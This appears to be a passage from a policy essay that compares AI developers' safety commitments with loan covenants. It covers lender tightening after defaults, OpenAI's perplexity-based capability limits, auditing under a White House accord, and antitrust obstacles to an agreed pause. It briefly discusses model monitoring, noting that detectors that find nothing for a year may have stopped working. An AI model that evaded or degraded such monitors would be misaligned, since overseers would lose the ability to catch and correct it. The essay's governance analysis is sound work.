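OpenAI's response has a close parallel in banking. In *The Supply-Side Determinants of Loan Contract Strictness*, Murfin (2012) measured a loan contract's strictness by the probability that the borrower would breach a covenant. He found that banks wrote stricter contracts than their peers after some of their own borrowers defaulted, even when the new borrower was in a different industry and region from the ones that defaulted.

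So if Alder lost money on a shipping company, it might offer Marlow a limit of 5.5 instead of 6.0, even though nothing about packaging had changed. Murfin attributes this to a default making a bank doubt its own ability to judge borrowers. Similarly, after OpenAI misjudged one model, it required the new monitoring for training and tests with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

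A bank that hasn't suffered losses has less reason to tighten, so Marlow could move its business from Alder to Birch. If developers learn mainly from their own accidents, each may need to have one before it becomes more careful. A developer that does become more careful will also be competing with others that haven't.

Lenders don't respond to every kind of loss, either. *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions* (Buccola and Nini, 2022) compares new loan contracts after the J.Crew and Serta deals. After Serta, new contracts quickly added protection against a majority of lenders moving the others down the order of repayment. Contracts changed much less after J.Crew, and most borrowers kept the freedom to move assets out of their lenders' reach.

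One possible reason is that companies often move assets between subsidiaries in the ordinary course of business, so a ban would be expensive, whereas healthy companies seldom need to push one group of lenders behind another. If this is right, the protections that least disrupt ordinary business come back first. AI developers would then adopt better monitoring sooner than they would restore a commitment to stop.

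In early 2026, lenders won tighter terms in liability management transactions, but those terms bind only companies that have already caused trouble. They do little to protect lenders to the next such company, whose contract may well include wording meant to get around the Serta ruling.

### How long the caution lasts

Covenant-lite loans disappeared in 2008, but by the end of 2012 their share of the market had passed its 2007 peak. By this measure, the tightening lasted about four years.

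Losses seem to make individual lenders more careful for a while, but the supply of money has more influence on how long the whole market stays careful. By 2012, money had returned to loan funds, though lenders hadn't forgotten the crisis. Loans were stricter in March 2026 because lenders gained bargaining power when investors withdrew cash. That same spring, Moody's reported that banks had been loosening the tests on credit lines, even though recoveries had been falling.

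AI developers have had no shortage of investors or rivals, so their caution might fade faster than lenders' caution. Monitoring is a better sign of whether that caution lasts than a pause, which is meant to end. It slows every training run, and OpenAI can reduce it without asking anyone. OpenAI will be most tempted to cut it when a competitor is a few weeks ahead and the detectors have found nothing for a year. A year without alerts could mean that the models have become safer or that the detectors have stopped working, and a manager trying to save computing power would be unable to tell which.

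### A shared limit for rivals

Developers would find it easier to stay careful if their competitors had to do the same. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

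On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more definite proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

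OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model predicts three words in turn and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better prediction.

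This would give developers something closer to Marlow's ratio than a judgement about whether a model raises a risk "substantially". An outsider could calculate it in an afternoon using text the developer had never seen. OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

But a precise number can still measure the wrong thing, as EBITDA sometimes does. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Better tools can also make it better at breaking in, without changing the model. A limit on perplexity would therefore need tests of particular dangers alongside it. Developers would also have to agree on the test text, because a model scores well on passages it saw in training. They would need a common unit too, because different models divide text into different tokens.

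The proposal leaves out most of what a lender would put in a contract. Constantin points out that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It resembles a version of Marlow's loan that defines EBITDA but leaves blank the limit, the agent bank and the consequences of a default. The gaps are understandable because OpenAI presented the idea as a starting point, but the parties would disagree most about the missing terms.

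### The White House Accord and the problem of checking

The US government had already obtained a different kind of joint promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

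On 3 December the White House set deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. An auditor can start by checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but Marlow could pass that audit with a very weak covenant. The auditors' value will depend on whether they can see unpublished records and on who receives a bad report. If only the company receives it, the company can hire a different auditor the next year.

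Auditors could still make a shared limit more credible by raising the chance of detecting cheating, which lowers the penalty needed to deter it. For example, if a developer would save 200 million dollars by secretly skipping a safeguard, a smaller penalty could deter it if it were more likely to be caught.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion |
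| 25% | $800 million |
| 80% | $250 million |

A good auditor could therefore deter violations as much as making the penalty several times larger. But even near-certain detection needs a substantial penalty to deter companies, and the fines in the new state laws are around $1 million. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the government. Those relations might matter a good deal to companies that sell to the government or need its permission to build data centres.

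Some promises are also much easier to check than others. An auditor can confirm that a company has a safety team by asking to meet it. A promise not to train models with more than a certain amount of computing power is harder to check, because a developer could divide the work among several sites or describe a forbidden run as research. The auditor would need records of how the company used its chips, which are among the company's most closely guarded secrets.

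### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies several ways that AI companies could violate it, including limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive commercial information. An agreed pause looks most like a limit on output. If five packaging companies agreed to close for three months, their customers would face shortages and higher prices, and a court would be unlikely to consider whether the owners had good intentions.

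Safety is not an automatic defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to treat competition itself as harmful. AI developers could respond that they want to prevent a catastrophe affecting people outside the market, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

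The legal risk is enough to discourage them. About a week after Amodei's essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of harming paying subscribers by illegally agreeing to slow AI development, as ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported. Public essays and favourable replies don't prove an agreement, but defending such a case is expensive even if the companies win.

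AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from challengers (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

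The sceptics have some grounds for suspicion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower one. OpenAI had its own reason to welcome a pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by pausing. These motives don't make the danger less real, but they are a good reason not to let the leading companies write the terms alone.

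Developers can cooperate in many useful ways without slowing down. Felstead suggests that they test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, and pool computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. Accident reports could help with the problem in Murfin's data, since a developer that learned exactly how a rival's monitoring failed might fix its own without suffering a loss first. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

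An agreed pause is the hardest case. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether coordinating the rollout of new abilities needs special protection or is ordinary cooperation. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because each developer would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals. Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026, when he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

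### What lenders' pacts offer, and the developers who stay outside

Lenders now sign cooperation agreements before negotiating with a troubled borrower, and these are the closest financial equivalent of a safety limit shared by AI companies. Like AI companies, the lenders compete with one another, and each could gain by making a separate deal. Optimum Communications accuses its lenders of an illegal boycott, the same legal objection that shared AI limits face.

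Lenders have a stronger reason to join a pact than AI developers would. A lender left out might end up like those Serta excluded, with loans worth 25 cents on the dollar. An AI developer that stayed out of a pause could keep training, hire frustrated researchers and win customers from the companies that had stopped. Lenders' pacts are also signed contracts, so members can sue one another for breaking them, but OpenAI's proposal and the Accord give developers no such right.

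An agreement can still reduce risk even if not every developer joins. In the earlier example of five developers, if four agreed to keep their safeguards, they would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement possible with all five. The benefit would disappear if the fifth developer's own risk rose from 1 percent to about 4.1 percent, perhaps because it had attracted customers and staff from the other four.

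An agreement to pause depends much more on who is outside it. If the members are six months ahead of the best outsider, they can pause for six months before they lose the lead, or for less if the outsider learns from their published work or steals their model weights. All six companies with deadlines under the Accord are American, so it doesn't restrain developers in China or anywhere else. Members would probably insist on the right to resume if an outsider came close, which would give the agreement a competitor clause much like those that loosened the developers' separate promises.
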